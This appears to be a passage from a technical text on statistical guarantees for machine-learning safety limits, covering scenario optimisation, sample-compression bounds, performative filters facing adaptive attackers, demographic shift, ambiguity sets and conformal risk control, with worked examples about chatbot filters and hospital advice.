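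Thomas and colleagues are still right about the example, but for another reason. Scenario approximation needs a condition that a developer can check in each sampled situation, such as whether a filter handles a given prompt. The gap between groups can't be checked for a single applicant, because it is a difference between two averages. Each applicant does have a prediction error, but requiring that error to be small for every applicant would be a different and much stricter limit. An employer could treat a batch of applicants as one situation, but that would limit the gap within batches instead of in the population, and each sampled situation would use up a batch of records.

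Scenario approximation suits limits on how often something goes wrong, while the method of Thomas and colleagues also covers limits on averages and on differences between averages. Both methods apply when the limit concerns a rate and the model is simple. Control engineers often work on such problems. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses the binomial bound and the formula for N in a controller tested on a model of a Boeing 747.

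### A filter with a billion weights

The objection about convexity is correct for neural networks, and the formula also requires impractically many prompts. Suppose the filter is itself a language model with a billion parameters, and the developer wants ε = 1%. The formula then requires 200 × (13.8 + 1,000,000,000) prompts, or about 200 billion, all correctly labelled. With fewer prompts than parameters, the binomial bound equals 1, so it provides no guarantee. A sharper formula would not help much, because the average of V in a problem with d support constraints is exactly d/(N + 1). Reducing that average to 1% would still require 100 billion prompts.

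Even 200 billion prompts would not give a guarantee, since the theorem doesn't apply to non-convex problems. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, explain why researchers long thought the theory couldn't handle such problems. There may be no useful limit on the number of support constraints, and in an extreme case every sample is one. Training also usually finds a solution that is better only than nearby ones, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

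A held-out test avoids all of this because its sample size does not depend on the number of parameters. If a finished filter handles 299 fresh prompts without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that V is at most 1%. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same 1% bound requires 1,375 prompts. Calafiore and Campi recommended checking a computed solution on new samples, since the sample size needed in advance may be more than the optimisation software can handle.

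In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) combine the two methods. One of their examples is a drone that must reach its target in unknown winds. They train a policy in one set of sampled environments and apply a scenario theorem to its performance in a separate set. The policy is fixed by then, so they choose only the level of performance to guarantee. This is in effect a scenario problem with d = 1, so the size of the policy no longer affects the guarantee.

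### Counting the examples that mattered

Researchers in the scenario field have also tried to keep the guarantee on the training data by replacing d with a smaller number. A filter with a billion weights might depend on only a few dozen of its training prompts. Campi and Garatti proved in *Wait and judge* (2018) that a developer who solves a convex problem and then finds k support constraints can draw nearly the same conclusions as if the problem had had k variables from the start. In the example by Picallo and Dörfler, the problem has 30 variables, but the smallest of the 923 spheres is the only support constraint. Observing this lowers the bound on V from 5% to about 1.3%.

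Without a further assumption, δ applies only to all runs taken together, as it does for a procedure that can output No Solution Found. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot justify a claim about this run in particular, namely that, given its three support constraints, the probability that its V exceeds the bound for three is at most δ. They also prove that a mild prior assumption about how many support constraints tend to occur is enough to justify it.

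For non-convex problems, Geng and colleagues report a bound that depends on finding k samples that would reproduce the same solution by themselves. The reasoning is the same as for the simple bound above. The remaining N − k samples act as a fresh test, and δ has to be divided among all the possible values of k and all the ways of picking k samples:

ε = 1 − ( δ / (N × C(N,k)) )^(1/(N−k)).

The formula does not include the number of parameters. With 10,000 prompts and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 1.0% if the filter depends on 10 prompts, 3.3% if it depends on 50, and 30% if it depends on 1,000.

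Finding a small set of samples that reproduces the solution is hard. According to Geng and colleagues, the only general method certain to find the smallest such set tries all 2^N subsets of the N samples. Any set that reproduces the solution gives a valid bound, but even removing prompts one at a time to find a smaller set would mean retraining a neural network thousands of times.

Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm that Paccagnan and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the search by building the small set during training. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) describes the steps. The developer evaluates a fixed initial network on all the training data, adds the examples with the highest losses to the small set, and trains the network on that set alone. The developer repeats these steps with the new network until it handles the examples outside the set well enough.

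The finished network depends only on its starting point and the small set, so the remaining prompts can serve as test data. The starting point can be a pretrained language model, but only if its pretraining did not include the N prompts. Otherwise those prompts would influence the filter without counting towards k.

This is a form of sample compression, an idea that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. If a small part of the data is enough to rebuild a model, the model is unlikely to have memorised the peculiarities of the rest. Until recently, deep networks had no such method. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes Pick-to-Learn as very effective at deriving tight bounds for deep learning.

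According to *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026), the data needed grow roughly in proportion to k/ε, with an additional logarithmic factor unless the method is stable. A method is stable if removing an example outside the small set does not change the result. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) reports that the bounds for a related class of methods leave no room for improvement. *Learning by Compression* (2026) finds that compression-based estimates of a model's risk converge at the same rate as a simple average.

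For a large filter, a held-out test is still usually the better choice. A developer with 10,000 labelled prompts could train on 8,625 of them, test on the other 1,375, and certify ε = 1% if there were no failures. To reach the same ε with the formula above, the filter would have to depend on only about ten prompts. Sharper bounds for stable methods narrow the difference. Compression is most attractive when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, and when a few examples are enough to teach the task.

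### When attackers respond to the filter

Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, all of these assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. But a filter changes that distribution. Once it blocks a kind of request, people who want to misuse the chatbot disguise their requests, so the sample consists of attacks on a filter that is no longer in use.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, build this response into the chance constraint. They write P_x for the distribution of prompts that arrives when filter x is in use. They look for a filter x* that is the best choice among all filters y satisfying

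Pr(y handles a prompt drawn from P_x*) ≥ 1 − ε.

The same x* appears on both sides. It determines which attacks arrive and is also the best response to them. Zhu and Han call it a performative solution and show that it corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the developer nor the attackers can gain by changing strategy if the other does not.

A simple filter computes a harm score for every prompt and blocks those that score above a threshold t, its only adjustable number. The developer wants the highest threshold that catches 95% of attacks, to block as few legitimate questions as possible. The lower the threshold, the more the attackers disguise their prompts. Suppose that 95% of attacks score above 2 + 0.5t. With a threshold of 8, 95% of attacks score above 6, so the developer lowers the threshold to 6. The attackers respond with more disguise, 95% of attacks now score above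 5, and the developer lowers the threshold to 5. The threshold continues to 4.5 and 4.25 and settles at the self-consistent solution of 4, where 95% of attacks score above 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

Zhu and Han's method works the same way, except that the developer doesn't need to know how attackers respond. The developer deploys a filter, samples N prompts that arrive while it is in use, then trains and deploys the best filter that handles all of them. N grows in proportion to d plus the logarithm of the number of rounds.

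Whether the process settles depends on how strongly each filter affects the next. Zhu and Han bound this effect with a constant K. If the current filter changes by some amount, the best response to it changes by at most K times that amount. If K is below 1, the distance to the solution shrinks in every round. In the threshold example K is 0.5. If 95% of attacks instead scored above 1.2t − 0.8, a threshold of 4 would still be self-consistent, but K would be 1.2. A developer who started at 3 would move to 2.8, then 2.56, then 2.27, and end up blocking almost everything. According to Zhu and Han, K is small when the filter has only a weak effect on the attacks, and when some filter meets the limit by a wide margin whatever the attackers do.

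Their guarantee has three problems. The first is that it applies to the end of the process. Each new filter meets the limit for the attacks made on the previous filter, but attackers change their attacks as soon as the new one is in use. When the threshold drops from 8 to 6, the new filter catches 95% of the old attacks but fewer of the new ones. Under the assumptions of Zhu and Han, the extra failures are at most a constant times the distance between the two filters. They become rare only as the changes between filters become small, and the theorem gives no δ for the filter in use after any particular round.

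In their convergence proof, Zhu and Han also assume, generally wrongly, that the filter trained on N prompts approaches the best filter that meets the limit at ε as N grows. A filter that has to handle every sampled prompt instead becomes stricter as the sample grows. In the threshold example, the developer would set the threshold at the lowest attack score in the sample instead of the score that 95% of attacks exceed, and the lowest score keeps falling as more attacks are sampled. The same happens with the spheres of Picallo and Dörfler, where the allowed distance falls from 0.001 with 923 samples to 0.0004 with 2,230, even further from the correct 0.05. If the process settles at all, it will tend towards a filter that handles nearly every attack, which is safer than the developer asked for but blocks more legitimate questions. Discarding close to a share ε of the sampled prompts in every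 round could correct this.

The remaining problem is in Zhu and Han's example, which models an attacker who rewrites a prompt to maximise a score minus a penalty for straying from its original meaning. In their formula, this score is the margin by which the filter classifies the prompt correctly, so the modelled attacker makes the prompt easier to catch. Reversing a sign would fix the formula, but rewriting would then reduce the margin, and it would no longer be clear that any filter could meet the limit.

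Zhu and Han simulated a linear filter on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. In their charts, the simulated attacks move after the first round, and both the attacks and the filter's weights approach a stable position. They report no error rates, so the experiment does not show how many attacks the final filter misses or whether it meets its ε.

### Would real attackers settle down?

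Zhu and Han describe real attackers as unknown, varied and constantly changing, and warn that they may adopt unforeseen strategies. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem's condition that P_x depends only on the filter in use. Under that condition, if a developer went back to last year's filter, last year's attacks would have to return. Real attackers remember and share what worked, and invent methods that have nothing to do with the current filter.

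The theorem also requires that small changes in the filter cause only small changes in the attacks. This is plausible when thousands of people each try their own wording. It is less plausible once somebody publishes a method that works, because a large share of attackers may switch to it within days. A small update to the filter can trigger such a switch if it lets through an attack that the filter used to block.

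Sampling attacks is difficult too, because the developer has to label the prompts that arrive, and the best-disguised attacks are the most likely to be labelled harmless. Attacks also tend to be copies of each other, and a thousand variations on one method are not independent draws, so they may provide little more evidence than a single prompt. Developers can generate attacks by having people or models try to break the filter, as Zhu and Han do in simulation, but the guarantee then covers only attackers who behave like those testers.

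Even if all the conditions held, ε would be a poor measure of protection against a determined person, because it is the share of randomly drawn prompts that the filter fails to handle, and an attacker can keep trying. If each harmful prompt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. At 1%, it takes 69 attempts. To limit the probability that a persistent attacker ever succeeds, a developer should treat the attacker's whole series of attempts as one situation. Each sample in the test would then be a full series, with as many attempts as real attackers are likely to make.

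## A model used on a population that has changed

A model can meet different situations in use than in its safety test because attackers react to a filter, but the population can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose 90% of the hospital's patients write to the chatbot in English and 10% in Portuguese. The chatbot gives dangerous advice on 0.05% of the English questions and 0.3% of the Portuguese ones, so its overall rate is 0.075%, within the limit of 0.1%. The hospital then opens a clinic in a district where 40% of patients write in Portuguese. The chatbot's rate in each language stays the same, but its overall rate at the clinic is 0.15%, which breaks the limit.

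Researchers call any difference between the situations in the test and those in use distribution shift. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, studied the kind in this example. Thomas was one of them. In a demographic shift, the shares of some groups change, but within each group everything else keeps its distribution. If T is the attribute that defines the groups, such as language, then

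Pr(situation | T = t) is the same in the test and in use, for every group t,

while Pr(T = t) may differ. Let g′ measure the unwanted behaviour in the new population, as g does in the old one. A procedure can then satisfy Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ and still return models with g′ > 0 almost every time. More test data from the old population would not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of g.

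### Reweighting the safety test

Shifty, the algorithm that Giguere and colleagues propose, splits the data as the grade predictor did but changes the calculation in the safety test. If the developer knows the new shares, Shifty weights each test result by its group's new share divided by its old one, as in importance sampling. For the clinic, English questions get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and Portuguese ones a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. On average, the weighted rate of dangerous answers then equals the chatbot's true rate at the clinic, 0.15%, even though nobody has collected any questions there.

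The average squared weight is 2, so 10,000 test questions provide only about as much evidence as 5,000 from the clinic. Every group that the model may meet also has to appear in the test data. (The theorem as printed requires only that each group's share is at least zero, which is always true. It has to be above zero.)

Many limits concern only some people, and the weights must then reflect how that group's makeup has changed. One example is a limit on how often a model wrongly predicts that failing students will succeed. Suppose 20% of students in group A fail and 40% in group B, and that group B grows from half of all students to 80%. Its share of the failing students then rises from 67% to 89%, so the correct weights are 0.33 for A and 1.33 for B. Weights based on all students would be 0.4 and 1.6, which would overstate the error rate by 20%. Giguere and colleagues derive the correct weights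 with Bayes' theorem. The t-test in their safety test treats these weights as exact, although a developer usually has to estimate the failure rates used to calculate them.

Developers rarely know the new shares exactly, so Shifty also accepts an interval for each one. It finds the highest upper bound on unwanted behaviour across all the mixes that the intervals allow, and returns the candidate only if that bound is within the limit. Unlike in the insulin procedure, which divided δ among 27 policies, the developer doesn't have to divide δ among the infinitely many mixes, because only one of them is the real mix. The bound for that mix is too low with probability at most δ, and the highest bound is at least as high.

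If the intervals are wide, the chatbot will fail. With the rates above, it stays within the 0.1% limit as long as at most 20% of questions are in Portuguese, so an interval that reaches 25% should lead to No Solution Found.

For harms this rare, the t-test is unreliable, especially with large weights. Testing each language separately and requiring 2,995 clean answers in each would be safer. A chatbot that exceeds 0.1% in either language can be accepted only if it passes the test in that language, which happens less than 5% of the time, so again δ doesn't need to be divided between the tests. If the chatbot is within the limit in both languages, it is within the limit for any mix of the two, so nobody has to predict the mix. This takes twice as many questions, and it would correctly reject the chatbot in the example.

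### Simulated shifts and a real one

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student records and on data about 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The models trained on census data predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The limits concerned fairness between black and white people, while the proportion of men to women changed. The researchers drew training sets at random from the full data, set δ at 5%, and calculated how fair each returned model was under the old and new proportions.

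*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* reports that, when Shifty used the exact new proportions, its failure rate after the shift stayed below 5% at every sample size. Ordinary Seldonian procedures met the limits on the original population but often broke them on the new one. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn (which was designed for a related kind of shift) broke the limit on disparate impact every time, even before the shift. The Seldonian procedures are therefore the useful comparison, because they differ from Shifty mainly in lacking the correction. Some violations were small. RFLearn's models, for example, exceeded the limit on demographic parity by 0.0175 on average.

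The researchers ran only 25 trials at each sample size, and 25 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%. They also created the shift themselves by changing only the proportion of men to women, so the assumption behind Shifty held exactly. This is a good test of whether the procedure works when its assumption is true, but it can't show whether real populations change this way.

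Two groups reran the experiments. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, got results similar to the originals, but could compare them only with charts because the original paper gives no exact rates. They confirmed that Shifty reliably keeps models fair after a shift, but did not confirm that it does so without losing accuracy. They also note that differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because Shifty and its competitors used different classifiers and optimisers. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, report in the notes accompanying their code that Shifty never returned an unfair model, even with a new data set and a different classifier, and that it lost about 3% in accuracy compared with the other fairness methods. They did not find enough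 evidence that more training data prevents Shifty from returning No Solution Found.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, included a real change of population. They trained models to predict income from survey data for California and applied them in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method aims to keep the share of people with a positive prediction close to a target in any population. If a model makes positive predictions for a share r₀ of one group and r₁ of the other, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall share is

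r₀ + π (r₁ − r₀).

With r₀ = 80% and r₁ = 40%, the overall share falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1. If the two rates are equal, the overall share is the same for every π. So a model that satisfies demographic parity is also stable under demographic shift, though not necessarily at the level its user wants. Taturyan and colleagues therefore limit both the share's slope and its distance from the target. They combine 30 simple models, each trained on data reweighted to a different mix, with some auxiliary models.

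In all 11 states, the combined model stayed closer to the target than its competitors did. But its share of positive predictions still varied with the states' racial composition more than the theory predicts. Taturyan and colleagues note that the differences between states do not exactly fit the assumption of demographic shift. People of the same race in two states can differ in age, education and occupation, and a correction based on race alone does not account for those differences.

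The same difficulty would arise with language models. A developer could correct HC-RLHF's safety test by treating types of prompt as groups. Suppose 1% of the 4,000 test prompts are attempts to provoke a harmful answer, and their share could rise to 10%. Those 40 prompts would each get a weight of 10, and the whole test would provide about as much evidence as 2,200 answers to prompts from the new mix. The correction would account for harmful requests becoming more common, but not for people wording them differently, because that changes the prompts within the group.

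### Requiring the limit for every distribution in a set

A range of possible mixes is a simple example of an ambiguity set, a set of distributions for all of which a chance constraint must hold. In general, the requirement is

Pr(x is safe in situation W) ≥ 1 − ε when W follows P, for every distribution P in the set.

Operations researchers call this a distributionally robust chance constraint. It partly revives the worst-case planning that Charnes and Cooper rejected in the 1950s, when they refused to treat the weather as an opponent who could pick the worst winter imaginable. The opponent can now choose only a distribution from the set.

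Much of the early work used sets of distributions defined by moments, such as all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation. The heating-oil depot, with a mean winter demand of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000, needed 116,450 barrels to meet normally distributed demand in 95% of winters. It needs about 143,600 barrels to do so for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, by the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, object that such sets lead to overly cautious decisions however much data there are. A thousand years of records would give precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but the depot would still need about 143,600 barrels, even if the records showed clearly that demand is normal.

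Other sets contain all distributions within some distance of a central one. The central distribution is usually that of the test data, and the allowed distance is the radius. One measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose a model fails in a share p of situations under the tested distribution, and total variation may reach ρ. The worst case is then

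p + ρ,

because an opponent can replace a share ρ of harmless situations with ones in which the model fails. With ε = 5% and ρ = 3%, the developer needs p ≤ 2%. Showing this takes 149 tests without a failure, compared with 59 for p ≤ 5%. If ρ exceeds ε, no model qualifies, however good its test results, unless there is no possible situation in which it fails.

A set can instead limit the likelihood ratio, so that no situation becomes more than M times as common as it was in the test. The worst case is then

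M × p,

so with M = 2.5 and ε = 5% the developer again needs p ≤ 2%. At the hospital's new clinic, Portuguese questions become four times as common, so M = 4 and the worst case is 4 × 0.075% = 0.3%. This is twice the chatbot's real rate at the clinic, because the set also includes populations in which exactly those questions that the chatbot gets wrong become four times as common.

The choice between adding and multiplying matters most for very rare harms. If total variation may reach 0.2%, the additive allowance alone exceeds the hospital's limit of 0.1%, so every realistic chatbot is ruled out. A likelihood ratio of up to 10 is demanding but possible, since it requires a tested rate of at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean answers to show. For a harm that may occur at most once in a million questions, the same ratio requires about 30 million clean answers.

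But no finite M covers questions that had zero probability in the test, such as questions about a drug that came onto the market afterwards, because M times zero is zero. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann make the same criticism of sets based on divergences, which measure distance by averaging some function of the likelihood ratio. If the centre of the set is the observed data, each distribution in it contains only situations already recorded. A developer worried about unfamiliar questions therefore can't rely on a likelihood ratio, while total variation allows so many unfamiliar questions that no chatbot passes.

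### Paying to move probability

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other, so it takes into account how similar situations are. Moving probability from a winter with a demand of 119,000 barrels to one with 120,000 adds little to the distance, while moving the same probability to one with 200,000 adds much more. New situations are allowed, but they add more to the distance the farther they are from the recorded ones.

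For a fixed decision, the worst distribution within a radius r is easy to find. Suppose the planner has records of 100 winters, and the planned stock would have run out in two of them. In the next-worst winters, demand would have had to be 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 barrels higher for the stock to run out. With r = 50 barrels per winter, an opponent has a total budget of 5,000 barrels. It costs 3,000 to make the two closest winters fail, and the remaining 2,000 covers two thirds of the third. The worst-case probability of a shortage is therefore

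(2 + 2 + 2/3) / 100 ≈ 4.7%,

and the plan meets a limit of 5%.

*Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) gives an equivalent condition, adapted from earlier work by Xie. Among the share ε of situations closest to failure, the average distance from failure must be at least r/ε. The five closest winters are 0, 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 barrels from failure, so their average is 1,200, above the required 50/0.05 = 1,000.

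The calculation is pessimistic about how demand changes. If demand rose by 50 barrels in every winter, the plan would still fail in two of the 100, because the next-worst winter was 1,000 barrels away from failure. The worst case more than doubles the number of failures because the opponent puts all of the allowed change into three winters when the plan nearly failed.

Finding the best decision is harder than checking a given one. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann prove that the problem is equivalent to a mixed-integer program, which has both yes-or-no and continuous variables and can be solved with standard software. All of the program's constraints are linear if distance is measured in a suitable way, such as by adding up the absolute differences. The result covers individual constraints. It also covers joint constraints if the random quantities are not multiplied by the decision, as when ten depots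 must each hold enough stock for an uncertain demand.

They also examine two popular shortcuts. One limits CVaR, the average over the worst cases, instead of the probability of failure, and the other divides ε among the separate inequalities. Both can give much worse decisions than the exact method, and neither is always better than the other.

Mixed-integer programs can take a very long time to solve. Shen and Jiang show that the problem becomes convex under certain conditions if the set is centred on a smooth distribution, such as a normal one, instead of the raw records. The planner then has to trust that the smooth distribution is a reasonable centre.

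These exact forms need conditions that are linear in the decision, so they don't apply to training a neural network. A developer could still calculate the worst case for a finished model, but would need to know how far each tested situation is from failure. For each question used to test the chatbot, the developer would have to find the most similar question that would draw a dangerous answer. Nobody can do this reliably for thousands of questions, and the developer would also have to decide what makes two medical questions similar.

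### What the data can and cannot settle

An ambiguity set can allow for error in estimating the present distribution. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann describe research that uses data to do this, including a 2006 method by Erdoğan and Iyengar and a 2018 method by Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus that uses hypothesis tests. The idea behind the 2018 method is to keep every distribution that a test with error rate δ does not reject, so the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, a model that meets the limit for every distribution in the set also meets it for the true one. A training procedure that returns only such models therefore returns a violating model with probability at most δ, which makes it Seldonian.

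This guarantee doesn't need held-out data, because whether the set contains the true distribution depends only on the data. The developer can therefore search for a model on the same data without weakening the guarantee. But the method is cautious, since the set has to cover the whole distribution and not just one model's failure rate. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann note that the methods in this line of research lead to problems that computers can solve efficiently, but that some acceptable decisions remain excluded however much data the planner collects. Wasserstein sets can shrink to the true distribution as data accumulate, but they shrink slowly when each situation has many features. Under the general bounds, halving the radius with ten features takes roughly a thousand times the data.

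An ambiguity set can also allow for change after the test, but the data can't determine how large the set must be to do so. Records from before the clinic opened contain no information about who will come to it. More test data reduce the estimation error towards zero, but the developer still has to choose ρ or M.

A developer can allow for both by first using the test to find an upper bound on p, then adding ρ or multiplying by M. With 149 clean tests and ρ = 3%, the developer can say that if total variation is at most 3%, then with probability 95% over the data, the returned model fails in at most 5% of situations in use. The 95% is calculated, but the condition that total variation is at most 3% has no probability attached to it. If that condition is false, δ does not limit the model's behaviour in use.

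### Is the radius just another unknown?

The main argument for ambiguity sets is that developers can't avoid assuming something about change. A developer who applies the test results to next year's patients without any correction has in effect chosen a radius of zero. Shen and Jiang argue that considering distributions near the estimate as well is reasonable, since the true distribution is unknown in most practical problems. Writing down a radius at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it.

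The main argument against them is that the set only replaces an unknown distribution with an unknown radius. If nobody knows the distribution of next year's questions, it is unclear how anybody could know that it will be within 3% of this year's. The argument has some merit, because a total variation of 3% is hard to connect with anything the hospital's staff have seen. If a contract lists it beside δ = 5%, readers will easily assume that both figures are equally well supported.

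Taturyan and colleagues make a different criticism, which is that a general set wide enough to cover a realistic change also covers many absurd ones. Their example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a group makes up half of the tested population and could make up anything from 20% to 80% of the population in use. A set that covers this needs a radius of 0.19. For ε = 5%, different sets that are just large enough to cover the same change lead to very different requirements:

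| Type of set | Size needed | Highest failure rate allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes of the two groups | Shares from 20% to 80% | 5%, if both groups have the same rate |
| Likelihood ratio | M = 1.6 | 3.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.19 | 0.04% |
| Total variation | ρ = 30% | No model qualifies |

Taturyan and colleagues conclude that the general sets make a guarantee uninformative. That is a little too strong for the divergence, where a model that fails in 1% of tested situations has a worst-case failure rate of about 12%, which is weak but still informative. They are right in substance, though, because most of the caution in the lower rows concerns within-group changes that the developer had no reason to expect.

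One response is to use a narrower set that contains only plausible changes, as Giguere and colleagues do. An interval for each group's share is far easier to supply than a full distribution, but it is still a claim about the future. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) lists their method among those that assume some knowledge of the new population. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the intervals are wrong or the population changes in some other way. Using a narrower set is less cautious because it requires more assumptions, and the results from the 11 states suggest that those assumptions are only roughly true.

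The developer can also calculate the radius instead of choosing it, by finding the largest change at which the model still meets its limit. People who know the population then judge whether a larger change is likely. For the chatbot, the developer would report that the limit holds until more than 20% of questions are in Portuguese, which the clinic's staff can check against their appointment records. The staff would find it much harder to check a total variation of 0.025%, which is the corresponding figure for a chatbot with an overall rate of 0.075%.

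A developer can also use past changes to choose the radius. With ten years of patients' questions, it can measure how much each year differed from the one before and choose a radius that would have covered all of those differences. They are reasonable evidence about ordinary years, but a radius based on questions from the 2010s would probably have been much too small for 2020, when patients began asking about a new disease, COVID-19.

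## Limiting a model after it has been trained

A developer can also take any trained model and adjust one setting at deployment until past data support a limit on its mistakes. A hospital that rents its chatbot from another company has little choice but to do this, since it can't change how that company trains it. The approach also has advantages for a hospital that could retrain its model. It can work without access to the model's weights and with only a few dozen labelled cases, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

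### Setting a threshold by ranking past cases

Suppose a second model gives each of the chatbot's answers a warning score, and answers that score at or above a threshold go to a nurse before the patient sees them. The hospital wants at most 10% of dangerous answers to reach patients without the nurse seeing them first. It has 19 dangerous answers from earlier tests, and the three lowest scored 0.21, 0.34 and 0.41. It sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.34.

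This works if the next dangerous answer is exchangeable with the 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The next answer's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls below 0.34 only if it takes one of the bottom two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing this method, called conformal prediction, in the late 1990s. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds however bad the score is, but that how useful the result is depends on the score. If the warning scores were random numbers, the limit would still hold, but the nurse would have to read about 90% of all answers.

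Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from yes-or-no failures to losses of any size up to a maximum B. Let Lᵢ(c) be the loss in past case i when the setting has caution level c. The user picks the least cautious setting for which

(L₁(c) + … + Lₙ(c) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss in the next case. In the hospital's example, one of the 19 past answers falls below the threshold, so the left-hand side is (1 + 1)/20, again 10%. By the theorem, the expected loss in the next case is at most τ, provided that more caution never increases the loss in any case.

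### A limit on average and a limit with 95% confidence

The expectation in this theorem averages over both the past cases and the next one, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. But the hospital calibrates only once, so its threshold lets through a fixed share of dangerous answers, which depends on the 19 answers it used. Over many possible sets of 19, that share averages 10%, but it exceeds 10% in 42% of those sets and 20% in 8% of them.

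More data makes these violations smaller but not less frequent. With 999 past answers, the share that slips through is usually between 8% and 12%, but it still exceeds 10% in about 49% of calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiment on outlining polyps in medical images shows the same pattern. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that the model misses, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of that spread is noise from testing on only 781 images.

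Two related methods limit how often this happens. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, require that

Pr(expected loss at the chosen setting ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the calibration data. They compute an upper confidence bound on the loss at each setting, and choose the least cautious setting for which that bound, and the bound at every more cautious setting, is below τ. For the hospital's limit of 10%, the two kinds of guarantee compare as follows:

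| Guarantee | Fewest past dangerous answers needed | Threshold with 999 past answers | Calibrations that break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 9 | 100th-lowest score | About 49% |
| With 95% confidence | 29 | About the 85th-lowest score | At most 5% |

The method of Bates and colleagues also needs the loss to fall as caution rises. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, removed this condition by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test. One option is to divide δ among the settings, as the insulin procedure did with its 27 policies. Another is to fix an order in advance, usually from the most cautious setting to the least, test each at the full δ and stop at the first failure. This procedure can return a setting that breaks the limit only if the earliest such setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If no setting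 passes, Learn then Test returns nothing.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to guarantees that average over data sets the user never saw. Their method assigns random weights that add up to one to the observed losses and one worst-case loss. The user draws many sets of weights and requires the weighted average loss to be at most τ in, say, 95% of them. Conformal risk control uses only the average weights, which are all equal. When every loss is 0 or 1, Snell and Griffiths's requirement reduces to the exact binomial calculation behind the second row of the table, so the Bayesian and classical methods choose the same threshold.

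Neither guarantee implies the other at the same level. Meeting the hospital's original limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence still allows an overall risk of up to 5.1%, the ε + δ bound from the first section. If the limit holds only on average, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is at most 2%, since a rate above 2% in more than 5% of calibrations would push the average above 0.1%. Both figures are worst cases. A patient who asks one question has reason to care about the average, while the hospital has reason to care about the confidence because all its patients share one calibration, and a bad one harms many of them.

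### Moving from an old policy to a new one

A threshold on warning scores can only hold answers back. *Conformal Policy Control* instead changes how often a model gives each answer. It starts with a trusted old policy, which must already meet the limit, and a new policy that someone has optimised for usefulness. Blended policies between the two have probabilities proportional to

min(new probability, β × old probability),

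where β is the setting to adjust. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and only C is dangerous:

| Answer | Old policy | New policy | Blend with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 14% |

Setting β = 2 caps the new policy's 40% for C at 2 × 5% = 10%. The three values then add up to 70%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The result is the old policy if β is small enough and the new policy if β is large enough. If the limit on dangerous answers were 15%, the best β would be about 2.1.

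The developer can use the blend without retraining. They draw an answer from the new policy, accept it with a probability that depends on the two policies, and draw again after each rejection. In this example, they would always accept A and B but accept C only a quarter of the time. When β is small, drawing from the old policy instead leads to fewer rejections.

To choose β, the procedure uses importance sampling to reweight losses recorded under the old policy, and adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss. It starts at the smallest β, raises it step by step, and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds τ. Trying every β and keeping the largest that appears safe would favour values whose risk the data happened to understate. The cap also limits the weights. A record of answer C would count eight times under the full new policy, but counts just under three times under the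 blend.

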